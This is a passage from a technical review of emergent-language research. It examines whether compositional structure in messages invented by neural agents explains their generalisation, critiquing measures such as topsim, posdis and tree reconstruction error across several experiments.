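Conklin and Smith also tracked the link between regularity and generalisation over 800 training passes through the data. They fitted a regression to the first 100 passes of all 20 runs of the 250-unit networks, then repeated this, moving the window forward one pass at a time. Early on, more regular languages did considerably better on the harder test, but the relationship weakened until it was no longer significant. After 100 passes, accuracy fell steeply as entanglement rose, while after 500 passes the data points were scattered. The pattern on the random test was almost the same.

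Their explanation is that a language has to be regular enough for the task, and extra regularity brings no benefit. Variation did decrease during training (regression coefficient −0.038, p < 10⁻¹⁰).

A researcher who looks only at well-trained agents could therefore miss a real relationship. Here is an invented example with eight runs:

| Invented run | Regularity | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
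| 1 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 98.4% |
| 6 | 0.45 | 97.9% |
| 7 | 0.55 | 98.6% |
| 8 | 0.65 | 98.1% |

Across all eight runs, the rank correlation between regularity and accuracy is 0.88. Among the four runs above 90% accuracy, it is exactly 0. Those four runs differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

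This might explain part of the 2020 result, in which structure and generalisation were significantly correlated in almost no settings. But Chaabouni and colleagues selected runs by training accuracy, and agents that had mastered the training objects could still fail on new ones, as they did in small worlds. This selection therefore hides a relationship only to the extent that agents that train badly also generalise badly.

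A ceiling on accuracy doesn't fully explain Conklin and Smith's own result either. Accuracy on the random test was close to the maximum and barely varied, but on the harder test the 250-unit networks averaged 72.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±7.1 points. For 20 runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. The runs still differed a great deal, but late in training, regularity no longer predicted which ones did well.

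That fits the idea that the languages were regular enough and something else limited the agents' performance. It also fits Chaabouni and colleagues' view that, among trained agents, more compositional languages aren't better. No run had an average variation below 0.43, so Conklin and Smith leave open whether the correlation would return in nearly regular languages.

The early correlation also calls for some caution, because agents improve at the task and develop more regular languages as they train. A run that is further along will therefore tend to be ahead on both. The regression includes a time trend for each run but no term for a trend that all runs share. Conklin and Smith also acknowledge that regular languages may be easier for the receiver to learn, which could explain part of the early correlation.

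Excluding badly trained agents is right if we want to know whether a pair that already communicates well would benefit from a more compositional language, but including them lets us see how much regularity agents need to start communicating.

### Tree reconstruction error

A measure could detect more kinds of structure if it didn't expect each symbol to have its own meaning. Andreas's 2019 score, tree reconstruction error, allows this, because the researcher chooses the rule for combining the building blocks. The researcher also lists the parts of each input and the order in which they combine. With the best blocks for that rule, the score is:

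error = average distance between m(x) and m̂(x)

Here m(x) is the agents' message for input x, and m̂(x) is the message built from the blocks for the parts of x. An error of 0 means the blocks reproduce every message.

For language B, the result depends on the rule. If the rule is concatenation, the colour supplies the first symbol and the shape supplies the second. The first symbols for red objects are 0, 2 and 1, so any single choice for red is right only a third of the time. The same is true of the second symbol for each shape. On average, 1.33 of the two symbols are wrong, which is no better than building the same message for every object.

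Now suppose the rule is to add the blocks position by position, modulo 3. The colour blocks are 00 for red, 11 for green and 22 for blue; the shape blocks are 00 for circle, 21 for square and 12 for triangle. A green triangle is 11 + 12 = 23, and the 3 becomes 0 modulo 3, which gives 20, as in the table of language B. The rule also gives the other eight messages correctly, so the error is 0.

By my count, this rule reproduces 2,160 of the 362,880 lossless codes for nine objects, or one in 168, while concatenation in either order reproduces 72. Language B therefore has a regularity that most codes lack. But a listener could not pick the blocks out of a message as separate words, because every symbol mixes the contributions of colour and shape.

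In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) consider methods of this kind the most direct and reliable where researchers can use them. They cite a 2020 study by Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, who applied several measures to constructed languages with different types of compositionality. Tree reconstruction error was the only measure that classified all the languages correctly on its own. To use it, however, a researcher must know what the parts are and how they combine, which is rarely possible with photographs. The study also used it to assess how messages are produced, which might differ from how a receiver interprets them.

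### Compositionality as a short description

Elmoznino and colleagues avoid choosing a rule in advance by asking how long the shortest adequate rule is. Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. For a given language, it is

compositionality = K(Z) / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)]

Z stands for the meanings, W for the messages, and f for the rule that turns messages into meanings. The numerator measures how much there is to express. The denominator adds the length of the rule to the information needed to correct its mistakes. An arbitrary codebook scores about 1, because its "rule" is a list as long as the meanings. A language that expresses a lot with a short rule scores much higher.

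The textbook definition of compositionality is so general that even idioms such as "he kicked the bucket" satisfy it. Under the complexity-based definition, a language full of idioms scores low because each idiom needs its own entry in the rule.

Nine objects are too few to learn much about language B from this definition. Listing nine equally likely objects takes 9 × log₂ 9, or about 29 bits, and hardly any program is shorter than that. With 31 values per attribute, listing the 961 objects takes about 9,500 bits, but the rule for language B is still one line of arithmetic. If that line took 300 bits, the score would be about 32. Language A would score similarly, so both languages are highly compositional by this definition.

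Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so for given languages Elmoznino and colleagues estimate the denominator by training a neural network to predict meanings from messages, adding examples one at a time and summing its errors in bits. The estimate therefore depends on what the network can learn. In Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment, a new LSTM receiver scored 8% on new combinations with the larger version of language B. With a network like that, the estimate would make language B look almost arbitrary, despite its short rule.

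Elmoznino and colleagues applied this method to emergent languages in a referential game like those of Li and Bowling and of Ren and colleagues. Without iterated learning, the languages scored 1, the lowest possible value, and with iterated learning they scored higher. So not every emergent language counts as structured under a broader definition. But these weren't the languages that generalise without visible structure, because a language from which the network could predict unseen objects would have scored above 1.

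### Matching words to human concepts

In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) introduced the much stricter score that they later used in *CtD*. This score pairs words with concepts one to one. It is the number of word uses that the best pairing accounts for, divided by a total that counts either the words or the concepts in each message, whichever number is larger.

If languages A and B use different symbols in first and second position, each has six words for six concepts. In A, each word always appears with its own concept, so A scores 1. In B, each word appears once with every colour and once with every shape, so any pairing of words with concepts accounts for 6 of the 18 word uses, and B scores 0.33. No lossless code of this form can score lower, and a random codebook usually scores slightly higher.

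The method is useful for showing where topsim goes wrong. In one game, the sender had to convey a single concept, such as a colour, in one word, and there were 50 concepts:

| Type of message | Words used | Accuracy | Topsim | Best-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-Softmax | 18 | 86% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Quantised | 50 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Topsim is much higher for the language that has only 18 words for 50 concepts. One-word messages involve no composition, but the example still clearly shows that a language with an orderly vocabulary can have a low topsim.

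With rules of up to four concepts, the best-match score was 0.55 at most. Carmeli and colleagues also report why words failed to match. Ambiguous words accounted for 37% to 76% in these harder games, and surplus words, which they call paraphrases, for no more than 8%. Synonyms therefore explain little of the low scores, although the agents had few spare words to use as synonyms. The method can't distinguish an ambiguous word like "bank", whose meaning is clear from context, from one like a symbol in language B. It also assumes that the agents use the researchers' concepts.

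### What the definitions say about language B

The definitions agree about language A and disagree about language B:

| Definition | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning per symbol, whatever the context | Compositional | Not compositional |
| Conklin and Smith's four kinds of variation | 0 on all four | 1 on all four |
| Tree reconstruction error, concatenation | 0 symbols wrong | 1.33 of 2 symbols wrong |
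| Tree reconstruction error, addition modulo 3 | 0 symbols wrong | 0 symbols wrong |
| Complexity-based, in a large world | High | High |
| Concept best matching, separate symbols | 1 | 0.33 |

The usual measures can therefore miss two kinds of structure. The first is a vocabulary of word-like parts with synonyms, ambiguity or free order. Finding such a vocabulary in a "non-compositional" language would support the view that generalisation needs compositionality. The second is a rule that works without word-like parts, as in language B. Finding such a rule would explain how an entangled language generalises, but it would also confirm that agents can generalise without the property most researchers were looking for.

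Chaabouni and colleagues make the same distinction. In their example, the symbols r and l together mean "red" and "light", but other symbol combinations express red and light in other contexts. They call such a language intuitively non-compositional. I think that label is more useful, because a listener who knows the message for a light red object still can't recognise red in any other message.

### What the field relies on

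Bailey and colleagues list how 35 studies of emergent languages assessed compositionality. Many used more than one method: 26 tested generalisation, 26 calculated topsim, 20 inspected the messages by eye, and 12 used some other measure.

The two most popular methods are topsim, which can miss structure that is there, and generalisation tests, which can't show what structure is responsible for success. Using both doesn't solve the problem, because a language that generalises but has a low topsim might not be compositional, or it might have structure that topsim missed.

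Bailey and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the field settle on these two methods, mainly because both still work when nobody knows which concepts the agents use. They also want researchers to develop versions of topsim that allow for variation, for example by comparing messages without regard to order. That would help with a language like free-order A but not with language B, where the problem is that each position has separate symbols.

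### Could any result count against the claim?

Conklin and Smith explicitly treat generalisation as the sign that a language is compositional, because they think a language must be compositional to generalise. On that assumption, their agents' test accuracy alone establishes that compositional languages emerged, and the four measures of variation add nothing to that conclusion. The reasoning is circular, like that of Cogswell and colleagues (2019), and makes it impossible to test whether a language must be compositional to generalise.

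Any successful code must have some regularity, as a defender could point out. But this is a much weaker claim, which Chaabouni and colleagues have no reason to deny, and it is no reason to prefer codes like language A.

To make the claim testable, researchers would have to decide which rules count before they look at accuracy. They could, for example, allow each value a few synonyms, let the order vary, and let neighbouring symbols resolve ambiguity. The leaky language from 2020, whose first symbol resolves ambiguities in the other two, would probably satisfy these rules.

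The entangled language would probably fail a test of compositionality. Conklin and Smith write that a language would be non-compositional if every position encoded every part of the meaning. Each of the entangled language's three symbols carries a substantial and similar amount of information about both attributes, so the language is at least very close to non-compositional by that standard, yet it generalises almost perfectly.

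## Does the answer depend on the test set and the task?

Chaabouni and colleagues' agents with an entangled language scored 99% on a random held-out tenth of 10,000 objects. In training, the agents had already seen every colour with about 90 different shapes. Auersperger and Pecina think this test is too easy, because neural networks often do very well on new data that resemble their training data, whether or not they have learned to recombine parts. They expect compositionality to help when conditions change and a learner has only one or two examples of something new. They therefore don't find the lack of correlation between compositionality and accuracy on random held-out objects very informative.

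Kharitonov and Baroni question the choice of task. In most of these experiments, the receiver has to identify an object's attributes, which suits a compositional language, but another task might favour a different kind of language.

### One rare value

Auersperger and Pecina kept the 2020 reconstruction game, with two attributes of 100 values each, but made the value 0 rare. They used the same split as in their experiment with handwritten messages. The only training objects with a 0 are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the other 196 objects with a 0 form the out-of-domain test. Of the 9,801 objects without a 0, a random tenth form the in-domain test and the rest go into training. In each position, an ordinary value therefore appears in about 89 training objects, and 0 appears in only two.

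Two examples are enough for a learner that already understands a compositional code, and would be enough with a code like language B if the learner had worked out the arithmetic. The message for (0, 1) encodes a difference and a sum, so a learner that knows which number 1 stands for can solve for the other. An arbitrary codebook gives no information about the 196 missing objects. The test is hard, but it doesn't exclude entangled codes by definition, so it avoids the circularity of calling any code that generalises "compositional".

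Auersperger and Pecina also doubted that standard agents would ever show a benefit. Earlier experiments had relied on some runs developing a sufficiently compositional language by chance, and they saw no reason to expect this. They therefore built agents biased towards handling symbols separately. Each input symbol has two vectors. A recurrent network uses one to determine which symbols matter for the next output, and an attention mechanism then retrieves the other, which carries the content. This way, a symbol's content can reach the output without first being blended with its neighbours'.

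They trained 20 pairs of each type. The table gives average accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets, and the average structure scores.

| Agents | Training | In-domain test | Out-of-domain test | Posdis | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 91% (9) | 0% (1) | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Modified | 99% | 98% (5) | 42% (27) | 0.71 | 0.83 |

In Auersperger and Pecina's experiments, no run with a low posdis or topsim did well on the out-of-domain test, but many runs with fairly structured messages also failed it. They conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation. By contrast, Chaabouni and colleagues had concluded that positional structure is sufficient but not necessary.

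Auersperger and Pecina did not expect the noticeable difference they found in the in-domain results. The 7-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. They suggest that even a random test is partly sensitive to compositionality, and admit that this does not fit well with their own argument. But they also kept runs that never fully learned the training objects, which Chaabouni and colleagues had excluded, and these runs may account for some of the gap.

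### What the agents got wrong

The modified agents' out-of-domain accuracy clustered near 0, one half and 1. Auersperger and Pecina inspected the messages and answers and found that the agents usually got the ordinary value right and the 0 wrong. In a given position, an agent pair replaced 0 with the same wrong value whatever the other attribute was, as if it took every "0 circle" for a "7 circle" and every "0 square" for a "7 square". Pairs with accuracy near one half had learned 0 in only one of the two positions.

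An average of 42% and a standard deviation of 27 points would fit about five runs near 0%, thirteen near 50% and two near 100%. So complete success was probably rare, even among agents designed for it.

These errors look more like a gap in vocabulary than an inability to combine words. A pair that turns every 0 into a 7 still combines its wrong word correctly with the other value. Training also put very little pressure on the agents to learn the right word, because only three of the roughly 8,800 training objects have a 0. A pair could get all three wrong and still have a training accuracy of 99.97%.

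Auersperger and Pecina anticipate the objection that one or two examples are too few for a network to learn what a symbol means. They reply that needing more is the problem, because people seem to manage with so few. That is a good reason to want networks that can do the same, but the test then requires a network both to learn a symbol from one or two examples and to use it in new combinations, and a compositional code directly helps only with the second.

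Bailey and colleagues suggest that compositional agents can also fail by settling on a system of concepts that fits the training data but doesn't extend to the test set. They quote Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues, who argued in a 2021 paper that compositionality should be defined together with the features to which it applies. For example, a language in which 0 is another name for 7 is perfectly regular but has the wrong features.

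### Structure or architecture?

Auersperger and Pecina changed the networks, and the language changed too, so either could explain the better generalisation. Their control with handwritten compositional messages shows how much generalisation depends on the networks. On the out-of-domain test, the standard receiver scored 44%, and the standard sender, which had to produce such messages, averaged 83%.

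If the two agents' errors were independent, a pair with these abilities would succeed on about 37% of the objects, but the actual pairs succeeded on none. The standard networks alone could therefore account for most of the failure. The remaining 37 points could reflect an effect of the language or the difficulty of training two agents together by trial and error. The modified sender and receiver also did worse when they had to invent a language, falling from 99% and 100% on their own to 42%.

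Other work supports the claim that compositional messages are not sufficient. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, finds that receivers in standard signalling-game models don't interpret compositional messages compositionally. If such a receiver loses the information from one part of a message, it loses the rest too. Receivers understood the parts only in new models that Freeborn designed, including one with a minimal receiver that learns only from the individual components of a signal. Similarly, *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025) reports that, outside communication games, a neural network that represents each factor separately doesn't automatically combine the factors correctly in unfamiliar cases.

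The claim that compositionality is necessary has weaker support. A good check would use capable agents with unstructured languages, but the experiment had few. The standard agents had the less structured languages, but they couldn't pass the test reliably even with a perfect language. The modified agents could pass it, but few of their languages were unstructured (posdis averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.11). Their architecture also favours codes in which each symbol has its own content, so an entangled code might fail with these agents but work with others.

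Another problem is that Auersperger and Pecina calculated their structure scores from the messages for the out-of-domain objects. If a sender has no settled way to express 0, its messages for these objects will be irregular and the receiver will probably fail. Low structure and low accuracy would then have the same cause. We can't tell from the scores whether the language for ordinary objects was compositional, or whether its compositionality would have predicted success with 0.

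This choice also lowers the posdis of a perfect code. Each of the 196 objects has a 0 in exactly one position, so knowing one value always reveals something about the other. Even a perfect code that sends one attribute and then the other would therefore have a posdis of only about 0.77 on these objects. The modified agents' average of 0.71 is only about 0.06 below that.

Two results from earlier sections provide a useful comparison.

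| Test | Training examples of each value | Results with low posdis |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out objects, Chaabouni and colleagues | About 90 | Over 99% in one language with a posdis of 0.05 |
| Unusual combinations, Conklin and Smith | 375 on average | 81% on average for networks with a mean posdis of 0.08 |
| One rare value, Auersperger and Pecina | 2 of the rare value in each position | No successful run |

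Languages with low posdis seem able to generalise to unfamiliar combinations, but may fail to when examples are scarce. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it would fit the counting argument, since a compositional code needs fewer examples to cover the same objects.

### Later work on harder conditions

Auersperger's doctoral thesis, *Compositionality and Disentanglement* (2026), supports a more limited claim than the 2022 paper does. He finds that structured messages improve generalisation only when the learning process is constrained. He studied two kinds of pressure towards structure. One was compression, for example by penalising long messages, and the other was disturbing training by resetting agents or by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network while it learns.

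He also proposed measures of compositionality for the signalling games, based on grammars inferred from the messages. The rules of these grammars build larger units from smaller ones, and each rule has a probability. The more limited conclusion is easier to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which pairs of agents trained without such constraints could generalise with almost any degree of structure in their language. It also overlaps with the view that compositionality helps new learners, since a reset agent has to learn the language again.

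The benchmark *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) goes further and tests agents with shapes and numbers they have not seen before. The speaker sees an image of simple shapes, alone or in rows and columns, and sends up to eight characters from an alphabet of eight. The listener then picks the matching image from four candidates. After an initial learning phase, the agents practise with feedback on new shapes and larger numbers. The final test introduces more new shapes and numbers without feedback.

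Ten pairs of people each answered ten practice questions and ten test questions. Cooper and Cooper compared them with neural systems that compress an image into a message, reconstruct the image from the message and match the reconstruction to the candidates. The part that writes and decodes messages learned only to reconstruct images in the "fixed" version, but also trained on the questions in the "adapted" version. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

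| Test accuracy | All questions | New shape | New number | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 84% | 73% | 69% |
| Convolutional system, adapted | 72% | 56% | 69% | 38% |
| Convolutional system, fixed | 66% | 58% | 38% | 62% |
| Vision-language Transformer | 65% | 47% | 50% | 31% |

People did much better than the systems on new shapes, but the best system nearly matched them on new numbers. The percentages are consistent with only 45, 26 and 13 questions in the last three columns, so the gap between 38% and 62% would be just three answers out of 13.

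The codes people invented are perhaps more informative. Most pairs reserved particular positions for the type of shape, the number of rows and the number of columns, much as a language with a high posdis would. These codes were quick to decode but failed when an image contained more kinds of shape or larger numbers than the positions could express. One pair instead wrote a code for the shape, followed by the total number of shapes in base 3. This pair made only one error in the test, on a familiar item.

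Both codes express shape and number separately, so posdis could rate them equally highly. But a code that gives each number its own symbol has no way to express a number that hasn't been assigned one, while numerals can be extended to new numbers. Separating the attributes is therefore not enough when the test contains new values, though we can't tell from a single pair of codes how much this matters.

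The benchmark can't yet show whether compositionality helps neural agents. Cooper and Cooper don't measure the structure of the messages directly, but treat success with unfamiliar images as an indirect sign of abstraction. They also warn that a system could score well just by recognising which images are unfamiliar.

### A language for each task

Kharitonov and Baroni varied the task but kept an ordinary random test set, a fifth of the 961 objects. Two of the tasks were those described earlier, naming the attributes and giving their difference and sum. In a third, receivers of the handwritten languages A (compositional) and B (entangled) had to compute two other combinations of the attributes, o = M·i + b modulo 31, where i is the pair of attribute values, M is a table of fixed whole numbers and b is a fixed pair of numbers.

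The table adds this task and a second type of receiver to the earlier results. Each cell gives how many passes through the training data the receiver needed to master it, followed by accuracy on new combinations.

| Receiver and task | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attributes | 5.3 / 97% | 20.1 / 8% |
| LSTM, difference and sum | 20.1 / 6% | 5.5 / 97% |
| LSTM, other combinations | 30.0 / 0% | 26.6 / 0% |
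| GRU, attributes | 5.6 / 97% | 37.2 / 10% |
| GRU, difference and sum | 57.4 / 6% | 5.7 / 97% |
| GRU, other combinations | 94.0 / 0% | 91.5 / 0% |

The receivers learned the training data perfectly in every case, including those where they got none of the new combinations right.

The symmetry follows from what the receiver has to compute. If g is the rule that turns an object into a message and t is the rule that turns an object into the correct answer, then the receiver has to learn

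r(m) = t(g⁻¹(m))

The receiver has to work back from the message m to the object, and from the object to the answer. When g and t are the same rule, the two steps cancel out and the receiver only needs to copy the message. This happens for language A with the attribute task and for language B with the difference and sum. In the other cases, the receiver has to learn modular arithmetic from examples, and these networks are bad at that.

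The same reasoning suggests that the remaining task would be easy with a third language whose messages contain the required combinations. For any single task, the easiest message for the receiver is the answer itself. Kharitonov and Baroni therefore suggest that researchers might drop compositionality as a goal and aim directly for languages that agents can learn quickly, pass on and use for new inputs.

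This argument holds for a receiver whose partner never makes a mistake, but in an emergent language the sender has to learn too. To describe a new object in language B, a sender that receives the two attributes has to calculate their difference and sum, the same calculation that receivers got right only 6% of the time. The 97% for language B therefore doesn't measure how well two learning agents would do.

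Including the sender breaks the symmetry between the two languages. When the task is to name the attributes, neither agent has to do arithmetic with language A, while with language B the sender has to do it and the receiver has to undo it. When the task is to give the difference and sum, one of the agents has to do the arithmetic with either language. Compositional messages thus have an advantage if the input is already a list of attributes and the task is to recover that list. The advantage over some entangled codes may be small, though, since Chaabouni and colleagues' agents learned one that worked for new objects.

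### Rotating the coordinates

Mixing two attributes doesn't always create extra work. In another experiment, Kharitonov and Baroni used points inside a circle of radius 1, with 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing. One language sent the point's two coordinates, x and y, each rounded to one of 100 values. The other turned the axes by 45 degrees first and sent

u = (x − y)/√2 and v = (x + y)/√2

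The point (0.6, 0.2), for example, becomes about (0.28, 0.57). The receiver always had to give the original x and y.

The rotated language also sends a difference and a sum, and each of its symbols carries equal information about both coordinates. By the definition used here, it is not compositional with respect to x and y. But across ten runs with each language, the receivers learned both at almost the same speed and made almost the same errors on new points.

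The receiver undoes the rotation by computing x = (u + v)/√2 and y = (v − u)/√2. The last layer of an ordinary network already calculates weighted sums like these, so the network can learn the rotated version as easily as the original. Language B is harder to undo because its numbers wrap around, so a small increase can turn the largest value into the smallest.

Whether the rotated language counts as compositional also depends on the choice of axes. It would be perfectly compositional for someone who described the points by u and v from the start, and nothing about a circle makes x and y the correct description. Attributes like colour and shape seem less arbitrary, but a network that works with photographs receives a long list of continuous numbers that may mix the two, rather than the attributes themselves. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that this insensitivity to rotation could matter in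 games with such inputs. If so, agents could communicate well about images and still get low scores from measures that use human labels.

### Do real tasks reuse the same factors?

Auersperger and Pecina reply that the tasks living things face tend to depend on the same recurring factors. They acknowledge that focusing on compositionality may not help in the short term with practical applications, where training on as much data as possible has worked best.

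The reply is strongest when one language has to serve several tasks. Suppose objects have a colour and a shape, with 101 possible values each, and three receivers get the same message. One needs only the colour, one only the shape, and one both. With language A, the colour receiver reads one symbol and has to learn 101 meanings. With language B, each colour appears in 101 different messages, so the receiver has to learn the arithmetic or memorise all 10,201 messages. Although the best message for a single task is that task's answer, a message for many tasks should contain whatever their answers have in common.

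Bailey and colleagues describe a formal version of this idea from a 2023 paper by Ren and colleagues. An observation x depends on a set of underlying factors G, and the correct answer y for a given task depends on some of those factors. A learner can break the problem into two parts:

- p(G | x), which factors are likely to be present, given the observation;
- p(y | G), which answer is likely to be correct, given the factors.

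The learner can reuse the step from observation to factors for every task and only has to relearn the step from factors to answer. This saves effort if the answer is easier to learn from the factors than directly from the observation. With language B and a task whose answer is the difference and sum, the useful factors are the difference and sum. The formalism therefore gives human categories such as colour and shape no advantage unless the tasks depend on them.

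A few experiments show that agents can benefit when factors recur. Bailey and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Korbak, Zubek and colleagues trained a receiver with one sender that named colours and another that named shapes, then paired the receiver with an untrained sender that had to communicate both. The resulting languages were more compositional and generalised better than those of agents without the earlier training. Another 2021 study, by Perkins, found some evidence that training on several tasks at once, each involving different combinations of factors, raises topsim. In *CtD*, agents that had learned words for single concepts could combine them to describe new objects, in some cases without further training.

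In each of these experiments, however, the researchers chose tasks that share the factors they had in mind. The results support the claim that a compositional language helps when tasks share such factors, but they don't show how often tasks outside the laboratory share them.

Testing that would require a set of tasks not designed around a list of attributes, such as the different jobs a robot has to do in one building. Researchers could first check whether a small number of variables is enough to solve most of the jobs. They could then train senders on some of the jobs, freeze their languages, and measure how many examples new receivers need to learn the others. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues used a related measure in their work on photographs, which Bailey and colleagues describe as how well agents could transfer what they had learned to an unfamiliar task after 10,000 training steps.

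Auersperger and Pecina's reply would gain support if the more compositional languages needed fewer examples on the new tasks, with the same kind of sender and receiver throughout. It would lose support if entangled languages did equally well, or if the variables shared by the tasks did not match the attributes people would name. With such a mismatch, a language could be well adapted to its tasks and still look unstructured when measured against colour and shape.

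## Does structure cause generalisation, or do both have another cause?

Auersperger and Pecina's modified agents had more compositional languages and handled a rare value better, but their networks also differed from those of the unmodified agents. When structure and accuracy rise together, the structure may be improving the accuracy, or something else may be improving both, such as longer messages, a better view of the input or a receiver that overfits less.

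### Hidden properties in video

Tomek Kaszyński reports a clear link between structure and generalisation in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, a preprint from March 2026. The agents watch simulated videos of balls that slide down a ramp and bounce. Each ball has one of five levels of friction and one of five levels of elasticity, which show only in how it moves. Two senders each describe a different ball, using two symbols from a vocabulary of five. The receiver has to say which ball is more elastic and which has more friction. Random guessing would get both answers right about a quarter of the time.

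Kaszyński held back five of the 25 combinations, so that every level of each property still appeared in four training combinations. The senders receive the video through DINOv2, a network pretrained on images, with its weights fixed. Each sender's language has to work for three receivers at once. The study uses iterated learning only in the sense that untrained receivers replace all three every 40 passes through the data.

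Posdis scores from 80 runs fell into two clusters, one below 0.3 and one above 0.4. Kaszyński calls the languages in the lower cluster holistic, but each of their two symbols carries information about both properties, so in this report's terminology they are entangled.

| Language | Runs | Accuracy on new combinations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional (posdis above 0.4) | 43 | 79.3% | 5.2 |
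| Entangled | 37 | 75.9% | 6.1 |
| One symbol from a vocabulary of 25 | 20 | 71.2% | 3.5 |

The difference between the first two rows is significant (p = 0.011), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6 points. Posdis and accuracy correlate at 0.43, so posdis accounts for about 18% of the variation in accuracy.

These 80 runs have the same architecture, message length and training procedure, and differ only in their random starting points. That rules out many alternative explanations, but the starting point can still affect both measures. A sender that picks up friction well from the video can more easily give friction its own symbol, and its receiver will also answer more questions correctly. Kaszyński checked 20 of the runs and ruled out vocabulary use as a common cause, since entangled and compositional languages used their vocabularies about equally. Comparing the two groups'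 training accuracy would help show whether the entangled runs had simply learned less.

### More senders, more symbols

In one experiment, four senders split the eight frames of each ball's video, each seeing two frames and sending two symbols. Over 80 runs, posdis averaged 0.999 and accuracy averaged 98.3%. These averages alone don't show that the near-perfect structure caused the near-perfect generalisation.

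The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, and the paper gives two figures for it. The 79.3% is the average of only the 43 compositional runs, although one table lists it next to the average posdis of all 80. Weighting the two groups by size gives 77.7% for all 80 runs. Other tables give 76.7% for the same condition, with an average posdis of 0.486 instead of 0.444. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but those tables may use a different set of runs. The table below uses 77.7%.

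| Condition | Symbols per ball | Accuracy on new combinations | Average posdis | Compositional runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for efficient messages instead of iterated learning | 2 | 70.3% | 0.165 | 0% |
| No iterated learning | 2 | 77.7% | 0.311 | 20% |
| Iterated learning | 2 | 77.7% | 0.444 | 54% |
| Iterated learning, longer messages | 4 | 87.1% | 0.345 | 35% |
| Three senders per ball | 6 | 98.1% | 0.998 | 100% |
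| Four senders per ball | 8 | 98.3% | 0.999 | 100% |

Iterated learning raised the share of compositional runs from 20% to 54%, but average accuracy was the same with and without it. This doesn't rule out a small effect of structure. If compositional languages are 3.4 points more accurate, increasing their share by 34 percentage points should raise the average by only 1.2 points, which is too little to detect when one condition has about 20 runs.

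Longer messages are a more serious problem for the view that structure causes generalisation. Doubling message length raised accuracy by more than 9 points, while posdis, a measure of compositionality, fell. An appendix gives 82.4% accuracy for messages of this length, which is still an improvement. The change gave agents 625 possible messages for 25 combinations, up from exactly 25. Chaabouni and colleagues likewise found that agents need more messages than there are objects.

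Kaszyński presents the longer messages as a control with the same bandwidth as four senders, and concludes that having several senders matters more than capacity. But the control uses four symbols per ball, which allows 625 possible messages, while the four senders use eight, which allows 390,625. Accuracy rises with the number of symbols throughout the lower part of the table, while posdis first falls and then jumps. The right control would be a single sender with eight symbols per ball.

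Using more senders also changes how the agents perceive the video. A benchmark network that compares two videos directly, without messages, is correct about 90% of the time, yet with four senders the agents reach 98.3%. A better language can't supply information that the senders failed to extract. Dividing the video among separate networks may have helped the senders extract more, or the narrow channel may have reduced overfitting.

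An experiment with videos of colliding balls also suggests that perception limits how much structure can improve accuracy. With DINOv2, moving to four senders raised posdis from 0.439 to 0.904 but accuracy only from 73.4% to 77.7%, close to the 78.7% benchmark for that network. With V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, posdis rose by a similar amount (0.456 to 0.962), but accuracy rose much more, from 75.0% to 87.4%, against a benchmark of 88.0%.

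On real footage of falling objects, messages became more compositional without much change in accuracy. Going from one sender to four raised the share of compositional runs from 20% to 90%, while accuracy on mass and bounciness together went from 50.8% to 52.8%. Each condition had only ten runs and the bounciness labels were noisy, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

A highly structured language can still communicate very poorly. When Kaszyński let DINOv2's weights change during training, average accuracy fell from 78.0% to 67.8%, and one run had a posdis of 0.993 but an accuracy of only 33.7%. Kaszyński suggests that this run separated features irrelevant to the task. Both symbols may instead have described the same property, because posdis doesn't measure whether a language covers every attribute. In that case, a receiver that guessed about friction and was right about elasticity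 two times in three would score about 33%.

### What the receiver does with the structure

A high posdis shows that each symbol is associated with one property, but not that the receiver uses the symbol to infer that property. To test this, Kaszyński froze one compositional sender (posdis 0.753) and trained new receivers on a question the sender had not been trained for, whether ball A's elasticity is greater than ball B's friction. Kaszyński then tested the receivers with one symbol blanked out.

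| Blanked symbol | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ball A, elasticity | −14.7 points |
| Ball A, friction | −0.4 points |
| Ball B, elasticity | −2.9 points |
| Ball B, friction | −15.2 points |

The receivers clearly rely on the two symbols that matter and largely ignore the others. This is good evidence that they use the structure, but it doesn't show that they would do worse with an entangled code. Chaabouni and colleagues' leaky and entangled languages differed in how much the receiver could rely on single symbols, but both exceeded 99% on new combinations.

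Accuracy on the new question was 93.8% with the frozen sender. Pairs trained on that question from the start reached 92.2% with two symbols and 87.5% with one symbol from a vocabulary of 25. The sender's messages can therefore be used for a second task without retraining the sender. However, all 20 runs with the frozen sender use the same compositional sender, whereas the other averages include new senders of varying quality. The comparison also lacks a frozen entangled sender, so these results don't show that structure caused the 1.6-point gain over the two-symbol pairs.

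A smaller transfer experiment does compare compositional and entangled senders. Kaszyński gave frozen senders videos of balls dropped straight down and trained new receivers. Average accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 32.7% for a random sender. Compositional senders did 2.8 percentage points better than entangled ones, which is similar to the difference on the original task, but the paper gives no significance test for this result.

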